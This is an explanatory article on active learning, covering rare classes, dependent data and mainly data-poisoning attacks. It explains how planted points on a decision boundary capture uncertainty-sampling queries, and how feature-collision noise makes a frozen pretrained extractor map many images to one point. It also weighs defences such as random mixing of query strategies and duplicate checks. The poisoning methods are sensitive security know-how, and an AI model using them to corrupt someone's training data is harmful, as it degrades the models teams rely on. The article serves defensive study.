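# Active learning under attack, with rare classes and with structured data

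## How active learning chooses what to label, and how the choice can go wrong

Active learning is a way of training machine-learning models in which the model helps select the examples that people label. In ordinary supervised learning, a team collects examples, labels all of them and trains a model on the result. Labeling is often the slow and expensive part. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that marking up a speech recording word by word takes about ten times as long as the recording, and marking up individual sounds takes about 400 times as long, so one minute of speech can take a trained linguist nearly seven hours.

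Active learning works in rounds. The learner picks some unlabelled examples, gets their labels, retrains, and picks again. Researchers hope that well-chosen examples will teach a model more than the same number of random ones, and on easy problems they do. Settles illustrates this with 2,000 Usenet posts, half about baseball and half about hockey. After 30 queries, a model that chose its own examples sorted 81% of posts correctly, against 73% for a model trained on the same number of random examples. Researchers call the second figure the random baseline.

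Active learning's advantage over random sampling comes entirely from choosing which examples to label, so anything that distorts this choice reduces the advantage and may make the learner perform worse than it would with random sampling. An attacker may plant examples for the learner to select. The class that matters may be so rare that the learner gets almost no examples of it. The examples may also depend on one another, which breaks an assumption behind many selection rules.

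### The loop, step by step

The pool is the set of unlabelled examples from which the learner may choose. The annotator (called an "oracle" in theory papers) is the person or system that supplies labels, and the label budget is the number of labels the learner may request. A query strategy, or acquisition function, is the rule that scores the examples in the pool to decide what the annotator sees next.

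1. A team gathers the pool and draws a small starting set from it at random. The annotator labels that set.
2. The team trains a model on the labelled examples.
3. The model computes a prediction for every example still in the pool, and the query strategy turns each prediction into a score.
4. The learner sends the best-scoring example, or a batch of them, to the annotator.
5. The newly labelled examples move from the pool to the training set, and the team retrains the model. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

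Older work usually queried one example per round. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) points out that this is impractical for neural networks, because one extra label has no measurable effect on a large network and every round needs a full training run. Most work therefore now queries in batches, which can be large. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies an attack on the active learning loop, the learner queries 1% of the pool per round, up to a total of 10%.

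Researchers usually treat the pool as closed, but Settles notes that nothing in the method requires this. A team that keeps a deployed model up to date will keep adding fresh data, which gives an outsider a chance to insert examples. Even without an attacker, the labelled set stops resembling the pool as soon as the learner starts choosing, so error rates and class shares computed on the queried examples do not carry over to the rest. A team that wants unbiased estimates has to use part of its labelling budget on randomly drawn examples.

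### Three measures of uncertainty

The simplest and most common strategy is uncertainty sampling, which queries the examples on which the current model is least sure. A classifier with parameters $\theta$ assigns each example $x$ a probability $P_\theta(y|x)$ for every class $y$. The most probable class is $\hat y_1$ and the second most probable is $\hat y_2$. Settles lists three ways to turn these probabilities into a score.

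Least-confidence sampling queries the example with the largest value of

$$1 - P_\theta(\hat y_1|x).$$

Margin sampling queries the example with the smallest gap between the top two classes,

$$P_\theta(\hat y_1|x) - P_\theta(\hat y_2|x).$$

Entropy sampling takes in the whole distribution, and queries the example with the largest value of

$$-\sum_i P_\theta(y_i|x)\,\log P_\theta(y_i|x).$$

With two classes the three always agree, since each picks the example whose probability lies nearest to 0.5. With three classes they can part ways. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for two examples, A and B (entropy uses natural logarithms):

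| Example | Class probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.777 |
| B | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.067 |

Any two of the three rules can disagree about which example to query. Margin sampling queries A, where two classes are almost tied. Least confidence and entropy sampling both query B, where no class has a high probability and none is close to zero. If B's probabilities change slightly, to 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, its least-confidence score drops to 0.45 and least confidence switches to A. B's entropy is still 0.997, so entropy sampling still queries B.

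Settles reports that the comparisons available in 2010 gave mixed results on which rule is best. Settles suggests that margin and least confidence suit a team that wants fewer classification errors, while entropy suits one that wants well-calibrated probabilities (strictly, a low log-loss). For an attacker, the differences matter less than one might expect, because when there are three classes, an example to which the model gives each class a probability of one third ranks first under all three rules.

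### Diversity, mixtures and expected gain

Uncertainty sampling can choose redundant examples, but only when it selects them in batches. If the model is uncertain about one example, it will be just as uncertain about near-duplicates, so the learner may request a hundred labels where one would have been enough. Several strategies try to avoid this redundancy, or avoid relying on the model's uncertainty at all.

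Core-set selection, which Sener and Savarese introduced for image networks, picks a diverse batch by minimizing the largest distance from any pool example to its nearest labelled example. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces BADGE, which combines diversity with uncertainty. BADGE treats the model's most probable label for each example as the true one, computes the gradient that label would produce in the network's last layer, and samples a batch whose gradients are long and point in different directions. *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) tests a version of expected-utility selection that retrains the model for each candidate under each label it might receive, averages the results weighted by each label's current probability, and queries the candidate with the best average.

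In that last rule, a "result" is the average probability that the retrained model assigns to the known labels and, for unlabelled examples, to the labels that the old model expected. The rule is slow because, with two classes and a pool of 10,000 examples, the learner must retrain the model up to 20,000 times before making one query. Settles describes a closely related family of strategies, expected error reduction, as the most computationally expensive in most cases.

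BADGE measures uncertainty by the length of an example's gradient, which differs from all three formulas above. The squared length is $\left(\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_{\hat y_1}\right)$ times the squared length of the network's internal representation of the example. If A and B in the table have representations of equal length, the factor in parentheses is 0.481 for A and 0.455 for B. These values are close, so the choice between A and B would depend mostly on what else was already in the batch.

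These strategies have performed unevenly. Ash and colleagues ran 231 experiments across network types, batch sizes and datasets, and often found that diversity sampling did better in early rounds and uncertainty sampling did better later. On complex data, core-set selection frequently did worse than random selection unless the network was convolutional, a type designed for images. BADGE generally matched or beat the best alternative, but its inventors ran these experiments. *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) cites an earlier comparison with similar results, in which uncertainty sampling beat core-set selection, and BADGE and other hybrids beat both. None of these comparisons involved an attacker.

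### The enrichment factor

Measuring how badly a choice has gone wrong requires comparing what the learner picked with what was there. The enrichment factor, used in drug discovery, is a convenient measure for this. In virtual screening, a program ranks a library of molecules by how likely each is to bind to a protein, and chemists test only the top of the list. *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* (Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha, 2024) describes the enrichment factor as the program's success rate relative to that of random selection.

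The same measure works for a learner and its pool. Let the pool hold $N$ examples, of which $m$ are of some kind of interest, and let the learner query $n$ examples, of which $k$ are of that kind. The enrichment factor is the kind's share among the queried examples divided by its share in the pool:

$$EF = \frac{k/n}{m/N} = \frac{kN}{nm} = \frac{k/m}{n/N}.$$

The last expression is the same number written as the fraction of that kind that the learner queried, divided by the fraction of the whole pool that it queried. Brocidiacono and colleagues derive the equivalent identity using Bayes' theorem. Suppose a pool of 10,000 examples contains 100 poisoned ones, and a learner queries 1,000 examples, 60 of them poisoned. Poisoned examples make up 6% of the queries and 1% of the pool, so the ratio is 6. The learner also queried 60% of the poisoned examples and 10% of the pool, which gives the same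 ratio.

The second reading is useful because studies of attacks tend to report its numerator. Zhi and colleagues, for example, measure the percentage of poisoned examples that the learner selects. If the label budget is 10% of the pool, dividing that percentage by 10 gives the enrichment factor.

Random draws give a factor of 1 on average, and the minimum is 0. *Open-source platform to benchmark fingerprints for ligand-based virtual screening* gives the maximum as one over the fraction selected when the selection is big enough to hold every item of the kind, and $N/m$ otherwise. A learner that queries a tenth of its pool therefore cannot exceed a factor of 10, and a factor of 9 at that budget is close to the worst case for poison.

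A defender wants this factor to be as low as possible for poisoned examples, since each one queried uses up a label and puts the attacker's material into the training set. Even a factor of 1 offers no protection in itself; it only means that the query strategy has not made matters worse. For a rare class the factor should be high, because those are the examples the team wants to find, but the labelling budget limits how high it can go. If 100 of the 10,000 examples belong to the rare class, a labelled set split evenly between rare and common examples needs a factor of 50, which is possible with 200 queries only if the learner finds all 100. With 1,000 queries the factor cannot exceed 10, and even a perfect strategy would produce a set that is nine tenths common examples.

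### Planted examples, skewed pools and dependent data

Poisoning means planting or altering training examples to damage or steer the trained model. It undermines the reason for drawing queries from a pool of real data, which is that people can make sense of them. In an earlier form of active learning, the learner composed its own queries. Settles recounts that when Lang and Baum tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, many of the generated images were hybrids that human annotators could not recognise as any symbol. Drawing queries from real data solved this problem, but a pool that strangers can write to may again contain examples that make no sense to annotators. The query strategy also makes the attack easier, because an attacker who places examples where the model is unsure can count on the learner to pick them. Miller and colleagues showed that such points can mislead a learner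 even when the annotator labels them correctly.

Nobody has to interfere for a skewed pool to cause trouble. Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation*, define the imbalance ratio as the size of the smallest class divided by the size of the largest:

$$\gamma = \frac{\min_k N_k}{\max_k N_k}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the classes are the same size. The pool above has 100 rare examples and 9,900 common ones, so its ratio is about 0.01. Random sampling reproduces this imbalance. Uncertainty sampling may do little better, because most of the examples the model is unsure about can also be common ones.

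Structured data consists of examples that are linked, ordered or composed of parts, such as graphs, sentences, tables and image-question pairs. Much of the theory assumes that examples do not depend on each other. The guarantee behind core-set selection, for instance, holds for examples drawn independently from a single source. In a network of linked pages, a label for one page may reveal much about its neighbours, so a score that treats each page on its own will overvalue some queries and undervalue others. When examples have parts, the number of possible answers can also be very large. A sentence of 20 words with nine possible tags per word has $9^{20}$ labellings, about $10^{19}$, which is too many to list when computing the entropy. Settles notes that finding the most likely labelling still takes little computation for standard sequence models, which helps to explain why least confidence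 is popular there.

These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can fail to help with another or make it worse. For example, random sampling keeps the enrichment factor at about 1 for poison, but also for the rare class.

### What an attacker may know or control

Attacks can happen during training or at test time, when the model is already in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the standard vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes poisoning as a training-stage attack. At test time, an attacker can present an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly so that the trained model gets it wrong. For example, markings on a stop sign can make a car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. These altered inputs never pass through the pool, but the examples a team chose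 to label through active learning still help determine how easily the finished model can be fooled.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker must both plant training examples that carry a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and later give the trained model inputs with the same pattern to set off the planted behaviour. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, which makes the attack hard to notice.

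The taxonomy from NIST (2025) also sorts attackers by capability. They may control some of the training data, the test data, the model's parameters or the source code, and they may also control labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker does not control labels, and every planted example receives its correct label. This is the natural case for active learning, where the defender's own annotator provides the labels. The remaining capability, "query access", means that the attacker can submit inputs to the model and read its predictions. It is unrelated to the learner's queries to the annotator.

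Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker knows nothing about it but can try inputs on it. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) lists what an attacker with partial knowledge may know: the input features, the type of classifier, its learning algorithm, the settings of that algorithm and the training data. For active learning, the list should also include the pool, which shows what a planted example has to compete with, and the query strategy, which determines which examples get labeled.

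Published attacks rest on quite different assumptions about these points. The table compares three of them. Its description of the earliest, by B. Miller, Kantchelian and others, comes from the later study by Miller, Hu and colleagues.

| | B. Miller, Kantchelian and others (2014) | Miller and colleagues (2017) | Zhi and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Adds one example per round | Sees all of it and adds one example per round | Alters 0.5% or 1% of new data before it enters |
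| Labels | Annotator may mislabel planted examples | Annotator labels by the best available rule | Annotator labels correctly |
| Model | Knows it after every round, and knows the true distribution of the data | Knows the current decision boundary and the labelled set | Knows architecture and parameters, but not the original training data |
| Query strategy | Knows that it is uncertainty sampling | Aims at uncertainty sampling, whatever the learner uses | Expects some uncertainty measure and scores by entropy |

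In 2017 Miller and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker knows the model only if the classifier is publicly available in a setting without security concerns, or if the attacker is an insider. They argued that active learning makes the model harder for an outsider to learn because it changes every round. The outsider would have to work out the new decision boundary by probing between one labelling and the next, and the number of probes grows with the number of input features. In 2019 Miller, Xiang and Kesidis were more willing to assume that an attacker fully knows the classifier, because secrecy is an unreliable defence, but they still doubted that the attacker would also know the details of any detector running alongside it.

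It seems safer for a defender to assume the later position. But the objection about timing does apply to attacks that need a fresh copy of the model in every round, and much less to one that needs access to the model only once.

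## Poisoned points on the decision boundary, and random mixing as a defence

Uncertainty sampling queries the example nearest to the model's decision boundary, so an attacker who places an example exactly on the boundary can choose the next query. In *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014), Brad Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues used this to attack a linear classifier. David Miller and colleagues, a separate team at Pennsylvania State University, re-examined the attack in 2017 with a more realistic annotator and tested a defence against it.

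Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012) had already proposed an "adding" attack and a "deleting" attack on active learning in *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*. Both made a naive Bayes learner (a simple probabilistic classifier) choose its examples less efficiently. In what they called an "open problem paper", Brad Miller and colleagues described weaknesses and proposed a software testbed for studying them. They argued that security needs active learning more than other fields do, because attackers keep changing their material and a classifier needs a constant supply of new labels to keep up. But in security, outsiders produce much of what enters the pool.

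### How a planted point captures the query

Both teams attacked a linear support vector machine. This classifier separates two classes with a straight boundary, and chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest labelled examples. It gives each example $x$ a score

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the numbers it learns. The boundary is the set of points where $f(x)=0$, and an example lies at distance $|f(x)|/\|w\|$ from it. Uncertainty sampling queries the example for which this distance is smallest.

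The attacker in the 2017 version takes every example the learner holds, labelled or not, and moves it straight onto the boundary:

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

Each $x'$ has a score of zero, so no real example can lie closer to the decision boundary. The attacker now has about 200 candidates and adds to the pool the one expected to help the learner least. The learner queries it, gets a label and retrains, which moves the boundary. The attacker then repeats the procedure on the new boundary.

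According to David Miller and colleagues, the attacker in the 2014 paper instead plants the point whose label would reduce accuracy the most. Finding that point requires knowing the true distribution of the data, which they considered wholly unrealistic even for an insider. Anyone who knew the distribution could write down the best possible classifier.

A correctly labelled point can still do harm, partly because the learner spends a query on a point the attacker chose for adding little information. The support vector machine also maximises the gap between classes, which probably adds to the harm. If a correctly labelled planted point lies just to the right of the best boundary, leaving a gap on the point's left can push the learned boundary further left than the best one.

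### What the annotator does with a borderline point

The two classes are equally probable on the best possible boundary, so a "correct label" there needs a definition. David Miller and colleagues accept two conventions. The annotator may always give the more probable class, or may give each class as often as it truly occurs at that point. As they read it, the 2014 attack follows neither convention, and its success depends on an annotator who may mislabel the planted points. They add that the earlier paper does not state this assumption very clearly.

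The disagreement matters because it affects how long the damage lasts. Correctly labelled points carry some true information about where the boundary should be, even if an attacker planted them, but mislabelled points may carry none. The 2017 team expected that mislabelling would let the attacker keep accuracy down indefinitely, though they did not test this. David Miller had softened his view by 2019, when a survey he wrote with Xiang and Kesidis called the 2014 assumption reasonable if the annotator is unreliable or working for the attacker.

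A human annotator can also refuse to label an example that belongs to neither class. This keeps the example out of the training set but still uses up a query and some of the annotator's time.

### Two small experiments

David Miller and colleagues began with the two-dimensional problem from the 2014 paper. The two classes are identical round Gaussian clouds centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the best boundary is the vertical axis. The team generated 105 examples of each class. They used five per class to train the first model and another five per class to turn its scores into probabilities, and left the remaining 190 examples in the pool. A separate test set had 200 examples of each class. The learner made one query per round, and the annotator always labelled according to the best boundary.

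In a single run with pure uncertainty sampling, nine planted points were enough to tilt the learned boundary away from the vertical. Averaged over ten trials, the attack reduced accuracy for the first 15 queries, after which the learner recovered. By then its training set had ten real examples and 15 planted ones. The recovery makes sense because, once the learned boundary is close to the best one, the attacker's correctly labelled points on it help to fix its position.

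The geometry of this problem also limits the damage, because an attacker has to turn the boundary a long way to add even a few percentage points of error. A boundary that passes through the origin at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical has an error rate of $\Phi(-2\cos\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The error rate is 2.3% with no tilt, 4.2% at 30 degrees and 7.9% at 45 degrees.

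The other experiment used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and the task was to tell 5s from 6s. The pool again held 190 examples, after the same split of 105 images per class, and the test set held 456 images of 5s and 462 of 6s. The annotator here was a support vector machine trained on the entire data set. Because a flat boundary separates all the real 5s from all the real 6s, every real image got its true label, and only the planted images got made-up ones.

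Some of the planted images looked like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other, because the formula for $x'$ adds or subtracts a multiple of $w$. In a linear support vector machine, $w$ is a weighted sum of training images, with one class counted positively and the other negatively, so this step blends in strokes from both digits. A person might well have refused to label such an image, but the machine annotator had no option to reject it.

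Over ten trials, uncertainty sampling was the best strategy when there was no attack and the worst when there was one. The attack delayed learning much more than it had in two dimensions. A likely reason is that the learner has more parameters to estimate, so a few wasted labels matter more. A line in the plane has two parameters, an angle and an offset, while a flat boundary among 784-pixel images has 784.

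### Mixing two query strategies

The defence is to choose the selection rule at random for each query, using uncertainty sampling with probability $1-p$ and another rule with probability $p$. David Miller and colleagues define the other rule as either random sampling or expected-utility selection. They keep some uncertainty sampling because it is good at finding classes nobody knew were in the pool.

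Suppose the learner makes 100 queries with $p=0.75$, and the attacker adds one boundary point per round. Uncertainty sampling makes about 25 of the queries, all of them on planted points. If the other rule never picks planted points, the annotator labels about 25 planted points, compared with 100 under uncertainty sampling alone. This number has a standard deviation of 4.3 across runs, so it will usually fall between 16 and 34.

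There is a complication if the other rule is random sampling. Planted points that the learner passes over stay in the pool, and later random draws can pick them up. With $N$ real examples in the pool at the start and $T$ queries, the expected number of planted points that remain unlabelled at the end is

$$N\left[1-\left(1-\frac{p}{N+1}\right)^{T}\right].$$

The learner has queried the rest. The table gives the expected number of planted points among 100 queries.

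| $p$ | Other rule avoids planted points | Random sampling, 190 real examples | Random sampling, 10,000 real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 77 | 75 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 38 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 22 | 0.5 |

In a pool as small as the one in the experiments, mixing with random sampling at $p=0.75$ would therefore let in 38 planted points rather than 25, and even pure random sampling would let in 22. In a pool of 10,000, the leftovers hardly matter.

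In return, the defender gives up three quarters of the queries that uncertainty sampling would have chosen. As a rough estimate, suppose that without an attack, one label chosen by uncertainty sampling is as useful as two random ones. Then 100 queries with pure uncertainty sampling are as useful as 200 random labels, while 100 queries with a mixture of uncertainty and random sampling at $p=0.75$ are as useful as $25 \times 2 + 75 = 125$. The defender would need 160 queries, or 60% more labels, to match the undefended learner. Under attack, if planted points are useless for learning and the pool is large, 100 queries yield about 75 useful labels, so getting 100 useful labels takes about 133 queries.

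This arithmetic also shows that average value alone does not justify mixing. If the values of the labels add up, the expected value of the budget is linear in $p$, so the best choice is always at one end of the range. With the numbers above, the defender should use only random sampling if the chance of an attack is above one half, and only uncertainty sampling if it is below. A mixture makes sense if the defender wants to limit the worst case, or if the two kinds of label complement each other, which has to be tested by experiment.

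### What mixing achieved

David Miller and colleagues found in both experiments that the mixtures did better under attack as $p$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75. On the digits, test error fell quickly and steadily at $p=0.75$. Without an attack, changing $p$ within that range made little difference. The label overhead was therefore far below the 60% in the example above, but the other rule in these mixtures was expected-utility selection, which is also an informed way to choose points.

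On the Gaussian data, pure random sampling withstood the attack but ended up less accurate than the mixtures. On the digits, it did well under attack but poorly without one.

Pure expected-utility selection ($p=1$) reduced error fastest at the beginning, and on the Gaussian data the attack barely affected it. But it drifted. It chose many examples from one class, and it settled on a worse boundary than the mixtures did, with or without an attacker. The way it scores a retrained model suggests why. Each example that is still unlabelled adds to the score

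$$\sum_c P_{\text{old}}(c|x)\,P_{\text{new}}(c|x),$$

where $c$ runs over the classes and the two probabilities come from the model before and after retraining.

This sum measures agreement between the old model and the new one. If both models give an unlabelled example a probability of 0.9 for one class, the example contributes $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. If the new model reverses the prediction and gives 0.1, the example contributes only 0.18, even if the reversal is correct. The rule therefore tends to favour labels that confirm what the model already predicts, a plausible source of the drift. In the experiments, the probabilities were based on just ten validation examples, which probably made the problem worse. David Miller and colleagues suggested estimating the class proportions and constraining the rule to respect them, but left this for later work. In the mixtures, the occasional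 uncertainty query partly corrected the imbalance.

Expected-utility selection is also slow. The 75 queries in the worked example could take nearly 29,000 retrainings with 191 candidates, and 1.5 million with 10,000. This is feasible for a small linear model but not for a large neural network. With a large network, the defender would have to mix in random sampling or some other fast rule, and would then need closer to the number of labels worked out above.

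### How far the results carry

The evidence is narrow. Each experiment had two classes, a linear model and a 190-example pool. In the Gaussian experiment, all ten trials reused the same 210 examples and varied only which of them formed the initial labelled sets. Averaging over these trials reduces the effect of the initial choice, but it cannot show how the result would change with a different sample.

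Querying in batches changes the problem more than the size of the pool does. The attacker in these experiments adds one point for every label, so limiting how often the learner uses uncertainty sampling limits the damage. Suppose instead that an attacker plants 50 examples in a pool of 10,000 before the start, and that they stay at the top of the uncertainty ranking. A learner that queries 100 examples per round, 25 of them by uncertainty, will have queried all 50 by the end of the second round. Without mixing, it would have queried them in the first. Mixing caps the number of planted examples that get in through uncertainty sampling, but the cap doesn't help if the attacker needs fewer examples than it allows. In practice, some planted examples may no longer rank as uncertain once the model has retrained, in which case even a short delay would help.

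The 2017 attacker also did not adapt to the defence. It always planted the candidate with the lowest expected utility, while the defence spent up to three quarters of its queries looking for the highest, so it is not surprising that expected-utility selection avoided the planted points. An attacker who knew about the mixture could plant some points on the boundary and others whose usefulness the current model overestimates. The 2019 survey notes that quite a few published defences have failed against attacks designed with those defences in mind. Random sampling is harder to exploit in this way because the chance of drawing a planted point depends only on how many there are, although an attacker who can flood the pool can still raise that chance.

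The same survey recommends choosing at random among several criteria at each step, including uncertainty, unusualness, pure chance and the likelihood that an example belongs to a category of special interest. This is partly for a practical reason, that a security team has reasons to want all these kinds of example anyway. But the survey's benchmark experiments cover other attacks and do not test this defence. In a backdoor attack by Zhi and colleagues, entropy sampling selected 89.4% of the poisoned images, while random sampling selected only 8.6%. They also name randomised or combined query strategies as a promising defence, but do not test one.

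*Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) tests mixing without an attacker, using half of the label budget for examples the model is unsure about and half for examples it is confident about. It reports that this even split improved accuracy and made better use of the label budget on image collections much larger than the 2017 pools, including CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. This fits the earlier finding that a learner can move a large share of its queries away from uncertainty sampling with little loss in performance. However, the method was not designed as a defence, and the paper acknowledges that active learning may be vulnerable to poisoning.

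Random selection can also come after labelling. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that predictions from training on random subsets of the training set will not change as long as the number of poisoned examples stays below a computable limit. Such guarantees depend on poison being scarce. If one of 100 labelled examples is poisoned, a random subset of ten avoids it 90% of the time. If 25 are poisoned, as in the worked example with $p=0.75$, the subset avoids them all only about 5% of the time.

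## An attack on learners built on a frozen pretrained network

The attackers in the previous section had to study the classifier after every new label and plant a new point each time. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) describes an attacker who prepares everything in advance without ever seeing the classifier, and who only needs to know which public network the learner uses to process its images or sounds. The attacker aims only to ruin the model's accuracy and puts no hidden trigger in the planted items. Correct labels don't let the learner recover from this attack, although they eventually did on the Gaussian data.

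### Why learners with few labels freeze the network

Müller and Böttinger's learner obtains about 500 labels, which is too few to train a large image network from scratch. Transfer learning avoids this problem by reusing a network already trained on a different, much larger collection. This network, the feature extractor, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Müller and Böttinger then train only a small classifier, the head, on those features.

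The image experiments use resnet50 as the extractor, which has more than 25 million weights and outputs 2,048 features per image. A one-layer head for ten classes has 20,490 weights. Training all 25 million weights on 500 labels would probably make the network memorise its examples, so the learner keeps the extractor fixed, or "frozen".

Freezing also makes active learning faster, because an image's features never change. *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues, 2024) runs each image through the extractor once, stores the features and reuses them in every round. Researchers still freeze the extractor, as in *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026), which trains only a linear head on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. They have little reason to train the whole network, since *DINOv2* (2023) reports only modest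 gains from doing so.

This design is vulnerable because the head receives only the features. If a bird image and a horse image have the same features, the head cannot distinguish them.

### How different images end up at the same point

The attacker takes a set of ordinary images from different classes and adds faint noise to each one, so that the extractor maps them all to nearly the same point. For an image $x_i$ and an extractor $f$, the noise is

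$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \|f(x_i+\delta)-\mu\|_2 + \beta\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $\mu$ is the chosen point. The first term pulls the altered image's features towards $\mu$. The second keeps the noise small enough for an annotator to miss, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. The result is called a feature collision.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes the original feature-collision attack, from 2018. The attacker alters an image of one class so that its features match those of a particular target image, which causes the trained model to misclassify the target. Müller and Böttinger use no target image and instead set every feature in $\mu$ to zero. They chose zero partly because it makes the optimisation easier, and partly because real images almost never have such features, so a model starts out unsure about images that have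 them. They also tried a vector of ones and the average of the real features, but zero worked best.

The attacker can strengthen the attack by starting with images whose features are already close to $\mu$ and by planting equal numbers from every class.

### Why buying labels does not settle the question

An ordinary uncertain image stops being uncertain once the learner has its label and retrains. The planted images share one point, so the head has to give them all the same prediction, whatever their labels. Suppose the learner has bought $n$ planted labels, of which $n_c$ belong to class $c$. These labels add

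$$-\sum_c n_c \log p_c$$

to the training loss, where $p_c$ is the probability that the head gives class $c$ at $\mu$. The sum is smallest when $p_c = n_c/n$. With ten equally common classes, the best prediction is therefore 0.1 for each. This has an entropy of $\ln 10 = 2.303$, the highest possible value for ten classes, so entropy sampling ranks the remaining planted images at the top again. Each new label confirms that the prediction should stay where it is.

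Small imbalances barely matter, since the entropy is still 2.27 when one class turns up twice as often as each of the other nine. But if the attacker used only two classes, the entropy would fall to 0.69, and many real images would rank higher.

The labels are correct throughout. The annotator looks at a picture of a bird and calls it a bird, but the features that reach the head no longer contain anything specific to birds. A correct label at $\mu$ therefore tells the head nothing about how to recognise a class. (Natural examples that a model cannot learn can trap a learner in a similar way.)

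Setting $\mu$ to zero also limits how a planted image can affect a one-layer head. Such a head multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds one constant per class. If all the features are zero, the product is zero whatever the weights are, so training on the image can change only the ten constants and none of the 20,480 weights. In practice the collisions are not quite exact, so the planted images may still have some effect on the weights.

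### What happened to images and sounds

Müller and Böttinger tested the attack on two collections of small photographs, STL10 and CIFAR-10, and on recordings of ten spoken commands such as "yes" and "left". The audio experiments used YAMNet, a public sound-classification network, as the extractor. In each case they planted 500 items, started the learner with 20 clean labelled examples and let it make 500 queries by entropy sampling. They made the planted items from data kept out of the training set and the final test set.

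The random rate in the table is the share of planted items that random sampling would have queried, and it is the denominator of the enrichment factors.

| Data | Layers in head | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Planted items among 500 queries | Random rate | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 1 | 86.2% | 34.7% | 500 | 12.6% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 43.2% | 26.7% | 500 | 1.3% | 77 |
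| Speech | 1 | 25.2% | 14.3% | 500 | 1.6% | 62 |
| STL10 | 2 | 84.4% | 70.0% | 430 | 12.6% | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 42.8% | 34.1% | 416 | 1.3% | 64 |
| Speech | 2 | 26.3% | 14.1% | 499 | 1.6% | 62 |

The first row gives the main result. Real images outnumbered planted ones by about eight to one, yet the learner used its whole budget on planted images, and accuracy fell from 86% to about 34%. The enrichment factor is $1/0.126 = 7.9$ if planted images were 12.6% of the pool. But the 12.6% seems to be a percentage of the real images alone, in which case planted images were about one ninth of the pool and the factor is about 9. Either way, the factor is as high as it can be, because the learner chose only planted images.

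Müller and Böttinger also report a 94.8% success rate with planted items outnumbered fifty to one. That figure matches the average of the six runs in the table, but the ratio in those runs ranged from about eight to one to nearly eighty to one. The accuracy drop of more than 50 points occurred in only one run, and a two-layer head lost 14 points on the same images.

Much of the damage may come from a lack of useful labels. On STL10, the one-layer head had only its first 20 clean labels and reached 34.7%. The two-layer head also queried 70 real images, which gave it 90 clean labels, and it reached 70%. The heads differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Müller and Böttinger do not report a test of each head after its first 20 labels, which would show how much harm the planted items do beyond wasting the budget.

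The attack takes little computing time to prepare. Making one planted item took between one and two minutes on an ordinary processor, so 500 images for STL10 would take about 16 hours. It is less certain that annotators would miss the changes. The published examples look very much like the originals, but the experiments simulated the annotator, so they did not test whether a person would become suspicious.

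### Training the extractor too

Müller and Böttinger found one defence that worked. They unfroze the extractor and trained it together with the head, and they report that this completely cancelled the attack, though they give no accuracy figures for it. The planted images are still different pictures, so an extractor that can change can learn to separate them again.

Unfreezing the network is hard to do in time because training 25 million weights takes many more labels than the learner has at the start. Until it has enough, the attack controls which images it gets labeled. In the STL10 run, the learner would have reached 520 labels with only 20 of them on clean images. Unfreezing also takes far more computation and brings back the risk of overfitting that led the team to freeze the network.

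The labels on planted images may still become useful once the extractor starts to learn, because each planted image is a real photograph with a little noise added. If so, the attack delays learning more than it wastes the labeling budget, although the learner has still lost the chance to choose its examples.

Switching to a different frozen extractor might achieve the same thing without new labels. The team would only have to run the pool through the second network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* explains that features that collide in one network need not collide in another. An attacker can prepare for the switch by making images that collide in several networks at once. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) considers this realistic because most teams choose from a small set of standard public models. A less common second extractor would therefore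 be safer.

### Looking for duplicates, or spreading the queries out

Hundreds of different photographs with almost identical features should be easy to spot. A team could compare features before the first query, treat each tight group as one item and request at most one label for it. The team would then label only one of 500 images placed at a single point in feature space.

The closest test of this idea comes from ordinary training, where every example already has a label. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) filters out examples whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours in feature space. It caught 799 of 800 planted images from the older, targeted kind of collision attack and discarded only 0.6% of the clean images. Because this filter needs labels, in active learning it could remove poisoned examples only after the team had paid to label them,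 whereas a check for duplicates can run before labelling.

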